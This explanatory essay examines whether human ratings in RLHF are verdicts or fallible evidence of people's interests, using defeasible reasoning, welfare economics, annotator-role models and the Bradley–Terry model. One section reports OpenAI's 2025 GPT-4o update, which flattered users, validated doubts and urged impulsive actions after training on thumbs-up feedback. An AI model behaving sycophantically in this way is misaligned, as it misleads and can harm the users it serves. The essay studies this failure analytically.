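# Modelling human ratings as noisy evidence of a person's interest

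## What does it mean to say that a rating is evidence?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it for tasks where people can often recognise a good result, such as a clear explanation or a tactful letter, but nobody can write down a formula for one. A *rating* is any recorded human judgement of an output, such as a score, a thumbs-up, or a choice between two answers. A person's *interest* is what would be good for them, or serve what they care about, whether or not a rating reflects it. On one view, a rating is fallible evidence about an interest, as a thermometer reading is evidence about a temperature. On the rival view, the rating is itself the standard, so there is no separate fact for it to be wrong about.

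### How feedback trains a language model

The best-known version of the method comes from OpenAI. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers there used it to build a set of models called InstructGPT. They started with GPT-3, a language model that had learned to continue text from the internet, and first trained it on sample answers that people had written, before taking four more steps.

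1. People compare outputs. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and showed them between four and nine answers to the same prompt, which they put in order. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons.
2. Developers fit a reward model to the comparisons. A reward model is a learned function that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. Fitting adjusts it until the answers that people preferred tend to score higher than the ones they passed over.
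3. The language model trains against the reward model. It produces an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty holds the language model near its starting point, since hard optimisation against a learned score tends to exploit the score's mistakes.
4. More ratings check the result. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also ran automatic tests of truthfulness and toxicity, but labeller preference was their main measure.

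Human judgement enters this process twice, once as training material and once as the test.

Developers have since added other signals. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) surveys versions in which another AI system supplies the comparisons, and versions with "verifiable rewards", where software can check a mathematical answer or run a program. Human preferences still matter most where no such check exists. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course on these methods, gives the example of deciding which of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish is better. He notes that nearly everyone still trains on choices between pairs, though the choices may now come from users of a chat product as well as from paid labellers.

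### A fluent answer with a mistake in it

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to make a bean stew in a slow cooker. Answer A is friendly and well organised, and it tells them to put the kidney beans in with everything else and cook on low for eight hours. Answer B is curt and badly laid out, but it tells them to boil the beans hard for ten minutes first. Raw kidney beans contain a toxin, and a slow cooker on a low setting may not get hot enough to destroy it. The rater does not know this and picks A.

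The rater chose A over B, but would change their mind if they looked up the toxin. B over A is therefore their *considered judgement*, which is the judgement a person gives, or would give, with more time, information or experience of the consequences. The interest at stake is that of the person who wants to eat the stew without getting ill afterwards.

A rater's considered judgement and the user's interest agree in the simplest version of the example, but they can differ. Suppose the beans came out of a tin. The cannery has already cooked them, so the extra boiling in B achieves nothing, and the clearer recipe in A serves this cook better. A rater who had checked the facts about raw beans would still choose B, and would be wrong about this user. Real labellers are often in this position. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their labellers had not written the prompts, so a labeller could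 misread what a user meant. They describe the outcome as alignment to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their labellers and researchers.

Cases like the bean stew do occur. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) uses PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries described in their own words how AI systems should behave and held conversations with them. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%. Of 50 responses examined in the paper, 12 made factual claims, and nine of those contained at least one error. In two instances, the user had picked the option with the most mistakes. Two instances are too few to estimate a rate, and those two users may not have been among the 49% who asked for truthfulness. But they do show that a person can choose the less accurate answer without meaning to reward inaccuracy.

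### Verdict or evidence

If a rating is a verdict, A is the better answer because the rater chose it. The rater might choose differently after looking up the toxin, but that would be a new verdict rather than a correction of the first. If a rating is evidence, the choice raises the probability that A is better for the person who asked, and other information can outweigh it.

The same code can be used whether a rating is treated as a verdict or as evidence. InstructGPT's reward model, for example, predicts which answer a labeller would prefer. A reward model that predicted labellers perfectly would be perfect if their ratings were verdicts, but if the ratings are evidence, it would have learned much that is useful and also learned to score the dangerous recipe above the safe one.

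*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) formalises the idea that feedback is evidence. It treats whatever a person does in response to a robot as an observation about the reward the person intends. This includes choosing between two routes, pushing the robot's arm aside and switching the robot off. Someone who switches a robot off could have left it running, so their choice carries information about what the robot was about to do.

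The verdict reading is quite plausible for the goldfish poems. If a reader likes one poem more, and still does after a second look, it is hard to say what they could be mistaken about. The bean recipe is different, because the toxin does not depend on anyone's taste. Most ratings mix the two kinds of question, and a reward model has only one number to record the answer. Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length among the things this number has to cover.

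### What can defeat a rating

*Defeasible Reasoning*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines reasoning as *defeasible* when the argument is rationally compelling but not deductively valid, so its premises can be true and its conclusion false. For example, seeing a wall that looks red is a good reason to believe that it is red, until one learns that the lamp lighting it is red. The entry includes testimony among the sources of defeasible reasoning, and a rating resembles testimony because somebody has looked at two answers and reported which is better.

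Information that removes or weakens such support is a *defeater*. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, the philosopher John Pollock distinguishes two kinds with an example. Having seen only white swans, he concludes that all swans are white. Then Herbert, an ornithologist, tells him that some are not. Herbert's report is a *rebutting* defeater, because it is a reason to think the conclusion false. Next Simon, whom Pollock trusts, tells him that Herbert is incompetent. Herbert could still be right by luck, but his word is no longer a reason to believe that some swans are not white. Simon's remark is an *undercutting* defeater, because it is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion, but not a reason to think the conclusion false.

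Both kinds apply to the bean stew example. A food scientist who reads the two answers and says that A could poison someone rebuts the rating by giving a reason to prefer B. If instead the rating software recorded the rater's click two seconds after the answers appeared, too soon to have read either, that undercuts the rating without supporting B. We then have no more evidence about which answer is better than we had before the click. A training system that treated the second case like the first and flipped the label from A to B would record a preference for B without any evidence for it.

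A defeater can itself be defeated. In Pollock's story, the belief about white swans becomes reasonable again once Simon discredits Herbert. Likewise, the rater's choice would regain its force as evidence if we learned that the food scientist had read a different recipe. When two equally credible witnesses contradict each other and we know nothing else, Pollock advises believing neither. This situation is common in preference data. *Whose Gold?* (2026) finds that in MultiPref, a dataset with ratings from both ordinary crowdworkers and screened experts, two experts looking at the same item disagree 50.1% of the time.

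### Weighing a rating

A learning system usually needs a measure of how much a rating should count, so simply withholding belief is not enough. Probability theory provides this measure in three parts. The *prior* is the probability, before the rating, that A is the better answer. The *likelihood* is how probable the rating would be if A were better, and how probable it would be if B were. The *posterior* is the probability that A is better given the rating. A rating moves the posterior away from the prior only to the extent that the rating would be more likely in one case than in the other.

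Suppose A and B are equally likely to be the better answer, and a rater picks the better one three times in four, whatever the answers look like. If the rater picks A, the probability that A is better rises from 50% to 75%. Now suppose instead that fluency sways the rater, and A is the more fluent answer. The rater picks A nine times in ten when it is better, but still picks it six times in ten when it hides an error and B is better. The same click on A now raises the probability only to 60%. Learning that the rater never read the answers would be an undercutting defeater, because the click was then equally likely whichever answer was better, and the probability stays at 50%. A rebutting defeater is a second observation that favours B. If a food scientist who errs one time in twenty, independently of the rater, says that B is better, the 60% drops to about 7%.

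The prior and the likelihood are both assumptions. The likelihood includes a description of the rater, and the jump from 60% to 75% in the example came entirely from assuming a more reliable rater. Jeon and colleagues use a standard formula for the likelihood, in which people choose an option more often the more reward it carries. They also note that the full calculation is often intractable, so much work in the field computes only the single reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable. This shortcut drops the prior and gives one best guess with no measure of its uncertainty.

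### Errors that average out and errors that do not

Collecting more ratings corrects for some kinds of error but not others. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) starts from the survey researcher's rule that a response is a true value plus an error. Someone who watches three hours of television a day may report two hours on one occasion and four on another. Such *random* error falls on both sides of the true value, so averaging many responses reduces it. Averaging does not reduce *systematic* error, which is in the same direction each time.

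Chew and colleagues divide labelling error by its source. Momentary lapses, from tiredness or distraction, vary from one session to the next. Some annotators have lasting tendencies, such as strictness or a lack of specialist knowledge, whose effect a varied pool of annotators can dilute. Some items are hard in a way that leads different people into the same mistake, and adding annotators does not correct this. They tested the scheme on 500 pairs of sentences for which four annotators had judged whether one sentence followed from the other. When a label that differed from the consensus was counted as an error, the odds of an error were about nine times higher on ambiguous items, although the measure of ambiguity also came from the pattern of annotations. They add that on some tasks annotators may hold different but equally defensible views of the right label, in which case part of the disagreement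 is not error.

The bean stew example shows how much the distinction matters. If 25 raters judge independently and each is right 75% of the time, the majority is right more than 99% of the time. If fluency sways them as in the earlier figures, each is right only 40% of the time when the fluent answer hides an error, and the majority is right about 15% of the time. In that case, using 25 raters instead of one makes the result less accurate and also makes it look more certain.

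There is experimental evidence that fluent, confident writing produces this kind of error. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used hidden instructions to make language models answer more or less assertively. Crowdworkers marked the errors they found, and the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them when the answer was assertive. Carelessness does not explain this well, because raters in a related experiment marked down deliberately inserted answers to a different question more than 97% of the time. A separate group's overall quality scores rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), though Hosking and colleagues point out that better answers might sound more assertive. The researchers' own checks are also imperfect, and the models date from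 2023. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) similarly reports that evaluators became worse at recognising errors as answers became more plausible and fluent.

Agreement between raters is a poor guide to how well their ratings reflect a person's interest. Raters who all miss the same problem, such as a toxin, agree perfectly. Many projects don't report agreement at all. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, but many later projects give no such figure. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) reports that a review of major RLHF papers found agreement statistics missing from most methodology sections, so the ratings were assumed to be reliable. Agreement on overall results can also mislead, because a reward model trains on individual items. In *Whose Gold?*, expert and crowdworker labels ranked a short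 list of models in the same order despite disagreeing on individual items.

OpenAI encountered this problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Before the launch, OpenAI had tried the model on a small number of users, whose thumbs and side-by-side choices favoured it. Some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off, though none of them named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI relied on the users' feedback and released the update, then began withdrawing it within days.

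OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including the use of thumbs data, had together caused the problem. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI used it in both training and testing, so a larger trial of the same kind would probably have given the same result. The testers' unease was a reason, though a vague one, to doubt the good test results, and OpenAI concluded that it should have given that unease more weight. It wrote that it was responsible for deciding how "to interpret that feedback correctly", and promised to block future launches on the basis of such qualitative signals even when user tests looked good.

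## What could a rating be evidence of?

Users who clicked thumbs-up on OpenAI's GPT-4o update were reporting that they liked an answer in their own conversation, while testers were judging how the model would behave towards people in general. Anyone who treats a rating as evidence has to say what it is evidence of and whose interest it concerns.

### Whose interest a rating concerns

A user who rates an answer to their own question is reporting on how well it serves their own interests. They know things that nobody else does. If they asked how to cook a bean stew, for example, they know whether their beans are tinned and what they hoped to get from the answer. They can still be wrong about what the answer will do for them, especially if they rate it before cooking the stew.

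A rating from a paid rater, or *annotator*, is testimony about a stranger's interest. The annotator may have more time and better training than the user, but knows the user only through a prompt. The annotator also won't use the response, and their own interest is mainly in being paid.

Some ratings are not about any one person's interest. They may concern a matter of fact, such as whether an answer gives the right dose of a medicine, or something that depends at least partly on a community's views, such as whether a joke is offensive. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, notes that an annotator can supply evidence about a community's views either by being good at detecting what other people think or by belonging to a representative sample, as a respondent to an opinion poll does. The difference affects what counts as an error. If most people find the joke offensive, an annotator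 who predicts that they won't is mistaken, but a poll respondent who truthfully reports not minding it has made no mistake.

Developers often don't specify what a rating should measure. InstructGPT's labellers had to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that an annotator with that instruction could reasonably wonder whether to apply company policy, their own understanding of those words, or the community's.

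### Preferences as indicators of welfare

Welfare economists face a similar problem. In cost-benefit analysis, they compare policies by how much people would pay for them. They take willingness to pay as a sign of what people prefer, and measure welfare by how far people get what they prefer. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, object that people sometimes prefer things for other people's sake, and that false beliefs can lead people to prefer what is worse for them, so welfare cannot simply be the satisfaction of preferences. They argue that economists can still use preferences as evidence, because when people are concerned with their own interests and are reasonably good judges of them, their preferences reliably indicate what is good for them.

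The philosopher Daniel Hausman developed this *evidential* view in his 2012 book *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare*. In *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, Hersch says the view allows a choice to count as evidence of well-being when the person has true beliefs about the options, is competent to evaluate what is good for them, and is choosing for their own benefit. Hersch gives the example of a drink laced with arsenic. Someone who meets all three conditions won't drink it. Someone who does may not know about the arsenic, may be too distressed to judge well, or may be sacrificing themselves to prove to the authorities that the water supply is poisoned.

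Annotators often fail the condition about true beliefs. The bean stew rater failed it, and so did the crowdworkers in the study by Hosking and colleagues when they missed factual errors. An annotator can also be wrong about the user, for instance by believing that the user's tinned beans are raw.

Competence is a separate matter, because a person can know all the facts and still weigh them badly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, quote Hausman's examples of flaws that can distort a preference, including overconfidence, inattention, conformity and myopia. Inattention is an obvious risk for a rater making their two-hundredth comparison of the day. Myopia is more of a risk for users, who may enjoy flattery now but be worse off for it later.

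The condition that people choose for their own benefit roughly fits users rating their own conversations, though a user might mark down an answer because it could hurt somebody else. The condition doesn't fit paid annotators at all. The nearest equivalent is that annotators rate for the user's benefit, but a rating doesn't show whether they did. InstructGPT's labellers had some reason to aim at something else, since OpenAI had screened applicants partly on how often they agreed with its researchers.

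An annotator's rating reliably reflects a user's interest only if the annotator understands what the user wanted, knows the relevant facts, weighs them well, and is trying to pick what is best for the user. If any of these conditions fails, the rating can still be right, but only by luck. If each held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four would hold only about two-thirds of the time.

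Checking whether people are good judges of their well-being requires some idea of what well-being is, and philosophers disagree about that. Hausman relies on what he calls platitudes, such as that enjoyment makes a life better and illness makes it worse. On Hersch's reading, economists can use the platitudes to find the kinds of situation in which people choose well, and then trust people's choices in similar situations where no platitude applies. A developer could do the same with ratings. We know that food poisoning is bad for people without needing a theory of well-being, so the developer could test raters on recipes with known hazards before deciding how far to trust them on less obvious faults. This method assumes that raters who do well on the obvious cases also do well on the others, and they may not.

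Hersch objects that the same reasoning supports other measures just as well. Life-satisfaction surveys and life expectancy figures are also evidence of well-being, and when they conflict with people's choices, the evidential view gives no reason to favour the choices. Sarch (2015) similarly argues that Hausman and McPherson have yet to show that self-interested preferences are reliable enough, or that they are the best evidence available.

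This is a serious objection to cost-benefit analysis, which is built on preferences. It is less serious for treating ratings as evidence, because a developer can also use fact-checks, expert reviews and reports of what happened afterwards. But calling ratings evidence doesn't settle how reliable they are. To choose between its users' clicks and its testers' unease, OpenAI needed to judge how reliable each was on the question at hand.

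### Preferences as what welfare consists in

The main rival to Hausman's view is that being well off consists in getting what one prefers. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* contrasts this with the view that satisfying preferences merely provides evidence of welfare. If any preference counts, however ill-informed, then the rater who picks the dangerous recipe for their own dinner is better off with it. Few people would accept that, since the rater wanted a stew that would not make them ill. Defenders of preference theories therefore usually appeal to the preferences people would have if properly informed.

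The economist John Harsanyi gave an influential version in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977). He starts from a principle of *preference autonomy*, which holds that only a person's own wants and preferences can be the ultimate criterion of what is good for them. He then distinguishes a person's *manifest* preferences from their *true* preferences. Manifest preferences are those their behaviour shows, including any that rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. True preferences are those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. In a later paper, *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, he called the two kinds actual and informed preferences.

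In Harsanyi's terms, a rater who is choosing a recipe for themselves has a manifest preference for A and a true preference for B. The rating is then fallible evidence of the true preference. So a rating can be wrong on his view, as it can on Hausman's, but only in relation to the person's own preferences. Harsanyi admits that we often lack reliable information about other people's manifest preferences, and have even less about their true ones. His definition of a true preference is also more demanding than that of a considered judgement, because it requires all the relevant facts, which nobody ever has. And someone who gets what they would have wanted under ideal conditions, but does not want it now, may not feel any better off.

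Harsanyi and Hausman disagree about people who are fully informed and still choose what is worse for them. A hungry person who gives their sandwich to a starving stranger may understand the consequences fully. The choice is poor evidence of the giver's own well-being on Hausman's view, because they were not choosing for their own benefit. On Harsanyi's view, it is hard to say that the outcome is bad for the giver, since they would make the same choice after any amount of reflection.

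Harsanyi also excludes true preferences that arise from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. Suppose a user gives a thumbs-up to a message that will humiliate a former colleague, and would still want to send it after careful thought. The rating is accurate evidence of the user's true preference, but Harsanyi would not count that preference.

### Extension, evidence or authority

Coyne asks what annotators contribute when their ratings change how a system behaves. He gives three possible answers, which he calls extension, evidence and authority.

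On the *extension* model, annotators stand in for the designers, who do not have time to judge every case. An annotator should answer as the designers would. If the designers think an annotator got a case wrong, they have no reason to let the rating stand.

In the *evidence* model, annotators provide independent evidence about a fact or about a community's beliefs and preferences. This evidence gives designers who disagree with the annotators a reason to change their minds, which they would be irrational to ignore.

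On the *authority* model, annotators have some right to decide, so their ratings give designers a reason to act without first giving them a reason to believe something. Coyne compares such a group to a small legislature. He does not think a lone annotator could have this standing, or that any group has it automatically. The group would have to be a random or representative selection of the population, and the developer would have to agree to follow its decisions. To the objection that the developer still employs the annotators and sets the questions, Coyne replies that governments also set up independent agencies and then leave them to make their own decisions.

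The models lead to different ways of running a project. In the table, *agreement* means how often annotators agree, and *gold labels* are answers the designers wrote to check annotators against. Coyne splits the evidence model in two because looking for a fact and measuring a community's views require different methods.

| Model | Whom to select | What to ask | How to validate | How to combine ratings |
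|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | "Which best fits company policy?" | Gold labels, agreement | A single verdict, treating disagreement as noise |
| Evidence of a fact | People with relevant knowledge | "Given what you know, is this true?" | Agreement | Usually a single verdict |
| Evidence of a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | "Would most people find this offensive?" | Neither gold labels nor agreement | The share of people who hold each view |
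| Authority | A random, representative group | "Should the system be able to produce this?" | Neither gold labels nor agreement | A fair procedure, perhaps majority rule |

The advice on finding facts depends on annotators making independent errors and being right more often than not. Coyne draws on Condorcet's jury theorem, which shows that under those conditions a majority vote becomes more reliable as more people vote. He acknowledges doubts about how widely the theorem applies. It does not apply to the bean stew raters, because fluency sways them all in the same direction.

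Coyne classifies published projects mainly by how their developers described and justified them, and he counts InstructGPT as extension. Ouyang and colleagues, who developed it, wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". When hiring labellers, they preferred applicants who agreed with the researchers' rankings, with a flexible cut-off at 75% agreement, and they graded the applicants' sample answers to sensitive prompts.

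Coyne counts Anthropic's 2022 work on training a helpful and harmless assistant as an example of using annotators' judgments as evidence. The researchers mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. They selected people for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model rather than for agreement, and hoped to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd. Coyne's examples of treating annotators as authorities include "jury learning", a 2022 method in which a developer chooses which groups of annotators, in what proportions, determine a system's verdict. The developer still picks the jury, which shows how hard it is to hand over authority completely.

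Coyne calls combining the authority and extension models flatly inconsistent, because selecting annotators who agree with the designers, and overruling them when they disagree, destroys the independence that their authority depends on. Combining extension with evidence is usually inconsistent too, since annotators cannot follow both the designers' opinion and an outside standard unless the two coincide. He allows an exception when the designers want annotators to track the outside standard. Authority with evidence is the most plausible combination. For example, people have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because the jurors were randomly chosen.

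That exception could apply to many real projects. A developer who asks for truthful answers presumably wants annotators to find out what is true rather than guess what the developer believes, so screening them for agreement with the developer helps only to the extent that the developer is right. For example, a research team that didn't know kidney beans contain a toxin could reject the only applicant who did.

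Coyne finds smaller inconsistencies in both projects. OpenAI asked applicants how well they could identify speech that was sensitive for different groups, which treats the applicants as independent sources of knowledge. Anthropic kept a chat channel for discussing hard cases, which let its researchers' views influence the crowdworkers. Coyne also warns that a developer could claim to defer to experts or the public while keeping control, and so appear less responsible for the results than it is. He suggests that vague instructions may partly explain why annotators so often disagree, though he does not test this.

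Coyne mainly recommends splitting ratings up by the kind of question they answer and treating each kind differently. Deciding whether a medicine dose is correct requires evidence about a fact, while deciding whether a song lyric is offensive requires evidence about a community's views. The company can decide tone itself, because it has a legitimate interest in how its product talks to people. On whether a chatbot should take a stance on a political controversy, he favours authority, because the public has a claim to decide. Coyne concedes that separate processes cost more and that somebody still has to decide how much each answer counts when they conflict. He says the same three models apply to that decision.

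Under the extension model, ratings are still evidence in the previous section's sense, since a labeller's choice raises the probability that the researchers would choose the same way. But they are evidence of the researchers' judgement, and bear on a user's interest only as far as the researchers understand that interest. The authority model departs further from that sense because it treats a rating as a vote, and a vote cannot be inaccurate in the way a thermometer reading can. A vote can be invalid, for example if the voter pressed the wrong button or was bribed, but new information about the question does not show that the vote was wrong when cast.

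### Is there a hidden preference to find?

Hausman and Harsanyi both assume that correcting a person's mistakes would reveal something stable behind their choices. Infante and colleagues doubt this. They criticise *preference purification*, in which economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct the "latent" preferences that the person would have acted on if they hadn't made those mistakes. They associate it with Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, whose book *Nudge* recommends steering people towards choices that those people would themselves judge to be better.

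One of their examples is a 1990 experiment with coffee mugs. The experimenters gave some students a mug and asked what price they would sell it back for. They asked others to choose between a mug and various sums of money. Both groups faced the same options, since everyone would leave with either a mug or some money. Yet the sellers' median value for the mug was $7.12, and the choosers' was $3.12. It seems irrational for the wording to matter so much, but we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

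Their main argument concerns a man called Joe, who takes whichever of cake and fruit the cafeteria displays more prominently. They imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but also perfect self-control, unlimited powers of reasoning and knowledge of every published fact. SuperReasoner knows exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but he may still be unable to work out how much health should count against pleasure. If so, he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking the more prominent item, and he will behave just as Joe does. In that case, removing Joe's errors would not reveal a fixed preference.

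Infante and colleagues say that assuming it must means picturing an *inner rational agent*, a flawless reasoner trapped inside a shell of human psychology. They claim that the method works as if this agent existed, not that economists believe it does.

Hausman replied in a comment, "On the Econ Within", that much of the criticism came down to two familiar worries: latent preferences are difficult to discover, and acting on them may not respect people's autonomy. He also argued that we can learn what matters to Joe without assuming an inner agent. If Joe generally cares about his health and appearance, and deeply regrets his sugar binges, then his health and appearance matter more to him than sweets do. Experimenters could also learn what matters to people by offering them the options in an unbiased setting.

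Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden answer in *‘On the Econ within’* (2016) that Joe's regret depends on context too. He wishes he had eaten the fruit when he is in front of a mirror and not hungry. But if he had reached the till without enough money for the cake, he might have regretted the fruit. They see no neutral way to decide which mood reveals the real Joe. They also doubt that unbiased settings exist. Experimenters can ask people to choose between two options, or to price each separately. Neither method looks biased, but the two methods systematically rank some pairs of options differently.

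Philosophers have not settled the dispute. Thoma (2020) calls the argument a powerful critique in a discussion of a book in which Sugden restates it. *The Econ within or the Econ above* offers a way to keep purification without an inner agent. It defines rationality by whether a person's attitudes fit together rather than by how they reason, although it acknowledges that challenges remain.

The objection is weaker for some ratings than for others. Infante and colleagues accept that people make a mistake when they pay more for the same electricity, because the cheaper option is better whatever the buyer thinks. Similarly, nearly everyone wants a dinner that won't poison them, so a rater who misses the bean toxin has made a mistake by their own standards. But someone comparing a warm letter of condolence with a brief, restrained one may have no settled view about how much warmth matters. They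 might favour one letter when they see the two side by side and give the other a higher score when they read them separately. A reward model trained on such ratings still returns a number for each letter, but we can't tell from those numbers whether the rater had a stable preference.

### Ranking without a hidden preference

In work from 2007 and 2009, the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel tried to assess welfare without assuming that a hidden preference exists. Their method, as Infante and colleagues describe it, separates the objects a person chooses between from *ancillary conditions*, which are features of the situation that may affect the choice but should not count. In the cafeteria, the food is the object and its position is an ancillary condition. The method ranks two objects only if the person's preference between them does not change with the ancillary conditions.

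Suppose a rater compares the two letters of condolence several times, with each letter sometimes on the left of the screen. The method ranks the warm letter higher if the rater always picks it, but gives no ranking if they pick whichever letter is on the left. Bernheim and Rangel reduce the number of unranked pairs by discarding choices from "suspect" situations, in which something impaired the person's ability to pay attention, process information or carry out their intentions. If the rater picked the restrained letter only at the end of a ten-hour shift, an analyst could discard those choices and rank the warm letter higher.

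Infante and colleagues see this step as purification, since it removes choices that people made when their reasoning was impaired. Using the method requires specifying when the rater was thinking properly, but not what the rater really wanted.

This is a cautious and quite practical way to read ratings. Developers could show answers in both orders and give less weight to preferences that flip. Unlike a reward model, the method can also leave a pair unranked. Equal scores from a reward model suggest that two answers are equally good, which differs from having no grounds to rank them.

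This method handles the bean stew poorly. Recipe A's fluency is part of the answer, not the display, so a rater who doesn't know about the toxin will choose A on either side of the screen and at any time of day. The rater is paying attention and thinking clearly, so the situation is not obviously suspect. The method would then rank A, the dangerous recipe, above the safe one. A consistent preference can still be bad evidence of a person's interest, and showing this takes information from outside the choices.

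### Standards for a role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose a different target. They criticise assumptions they call *preferentist*: that people act roughly to satisfy their preferences, that rational agents maximise expected utility, and that an AI system should satisfy one person's preferences or the combined preferences of many. Utility here is a single number for how much someone prefers an outcome. The paper's stated aim is to offer a broad research agenda rather than a decisive argument for any one claim.

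Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hold that people construct preferences from reasons and values. A rater may pick one letter of condolence over another because it is tactful, or sincere, or suits the family. The click records the choice but not the reasons for it. It may also hide that the rater found the letter more sincere but less tactful, and had no common scale for comparing sincerity with tact. Preferences also change over time and conflict between contexts, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that they cannot serve as the target for a general-purpose assistant. They would reserve reward models for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade their values off against one another.

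Instead, they think an AI system should meet the standards that suit its social role. A general-purpose assistant should behave as a good assistant would, and the people it affects should negotiate and agree on what that means. This partly answers the objection from Infante and colleagues, because a rater can say whether a recipe warns beginners about hidden dangers without having an overall ranking of safety, warmth and brevity.

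But somebody still has to decide what to do when the standards conflict, for example when including every warning would make a recipe too long to follow. A standard can also suit an individual poorly. A rule that every bean recipe must include ten minutes of hard boiling would protect most cooks but waste the time of anyone using tinned beans.

Ratings would still have a role under this proposal, which Coyne's models help to clarify. The judgements of people who take part in agreeing on the standards carry something like authority, but the ratings of annotators who later check answers against those standards are evidence and can be mistaken. The rater who chose recipe A would be wrong about its safety but could still be right that it was easier to read.

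## How do noisy-choice models get from ratings to a reward?

To turn raters' clicks into the numbers a reward model returns, developers need a *rater model*, an assumed rule that gives the probability of each rating based on the answers' latent rewards. An answer's *latent reward* is an unobserved number that represents how well the answer serves the interest at stake. The *reward gap* (Δ) is the difference in latent reward between two answers. With a rater model, developers can find the latent rewards that make the observed ratings most probable.

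In the standard rater model, people tend to choose the better answer, but they make mistakes more often when the two answers are close in value.

### From Luce's rule to a choice between two answers

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a rule for choices among any number of options. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) reviews it alongside more than twenty other ways to derive the Bradley-Terry formula for choices between two options.

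Suppose raters see four answers and pick them 40%, 20%, 30% and 10% of the time. If we remove the last two answers, Luce's rule implies that the first will still be twice as popular as the second, so raters will pick it 40/(40 + 20) of the time, or two times in three.

If people's choices follow this rule, we can give each option a positive number, its *strength*, so that the probability of choosing an option is its strength divided by the total strength of all the available options. Only the ratios between strengths matter, since doubling every strength leaves the probabilities the same.

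The next step is to connect strength to reward. The usual choice is to set an option's strength to exp(βr), where r is its latent reward. Someone who chooses this way is *Boltzmann-rational*, a name borrowed from statistical physics:

P(choose option i) = exp(βrᵢ) / [exp(βr₁) + exp(βr₂) + … + exp(βrₙ)]

The *rationality parameter* (β) sets how consistently the person favours options with more reward. When β is 0, every option has a strength of 1, so the person is equally likely to choose any of them. As β grows, the person becomes almost certain to choose the option with the most reward.

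With only two answers, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(βr_A) gives a simpler formula:

P(A over B) = exp(βr_A) / [exp(βr_A) + exp(βr_B)] = 1 / [1 + exp(−βΔ)] = σ(βΔ)

Here Δ is r_A − r_B, and σ is the *logistic function*, which turns any number into a probability. Raters pick A 50% of the time when βΔ is 0, 73% when it is 1, 88% when it is 2 and 95% when it is 3. If A is the worse answer, βΔ is negative, and at −1 raters pick A 27% of the time.

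This is the *Bradley–Terry model*, and it is older than Luce's rule. Ernst Zermelo published it in 1928 in work on rating chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. The Elo ratings used in chess today are closely related to it.

Under the formula, the logarithm of the odds of preferring one item to another is the difference between two numbers, one for each item, as *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) sets out. These differences add across pairs, so the odds multiply. If raters prefer A to B by three to one, and B to C by two to one, they should prefer A to C by six to one, which can be checked against data. Raters who judge one pair on safety and the next on tone need not follow this pattern.

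### Why raters might choose this way

One justification treats a choice as a comparison of two noisy impressions. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone supposed that people perceive the strength of each item with some error and pick whichever seems stronger at that moment. Normally distributed errors give the Thurstone–Mosteller model, which is similar to Bradley–Terry. Errors from a *Gumbel* distribution, which has a longer tail on the high side, give exactly Bradley–Terry.

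Hamilton and colleagues describe a 1967 argument for each error distribution, which supposes that an impression is built from many small stimuli. The errors are normal if people average the stimuli, and typically Gumbel if the strongest stimulus decides the impression. We don't know which is closer to what happens when someone reads two chatbot answers, but it may not matter much, because the two models usually fit data about equally well. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) similarly gives each answer a distribution of possible scores, and recovers Bradley–Terry as a special case.

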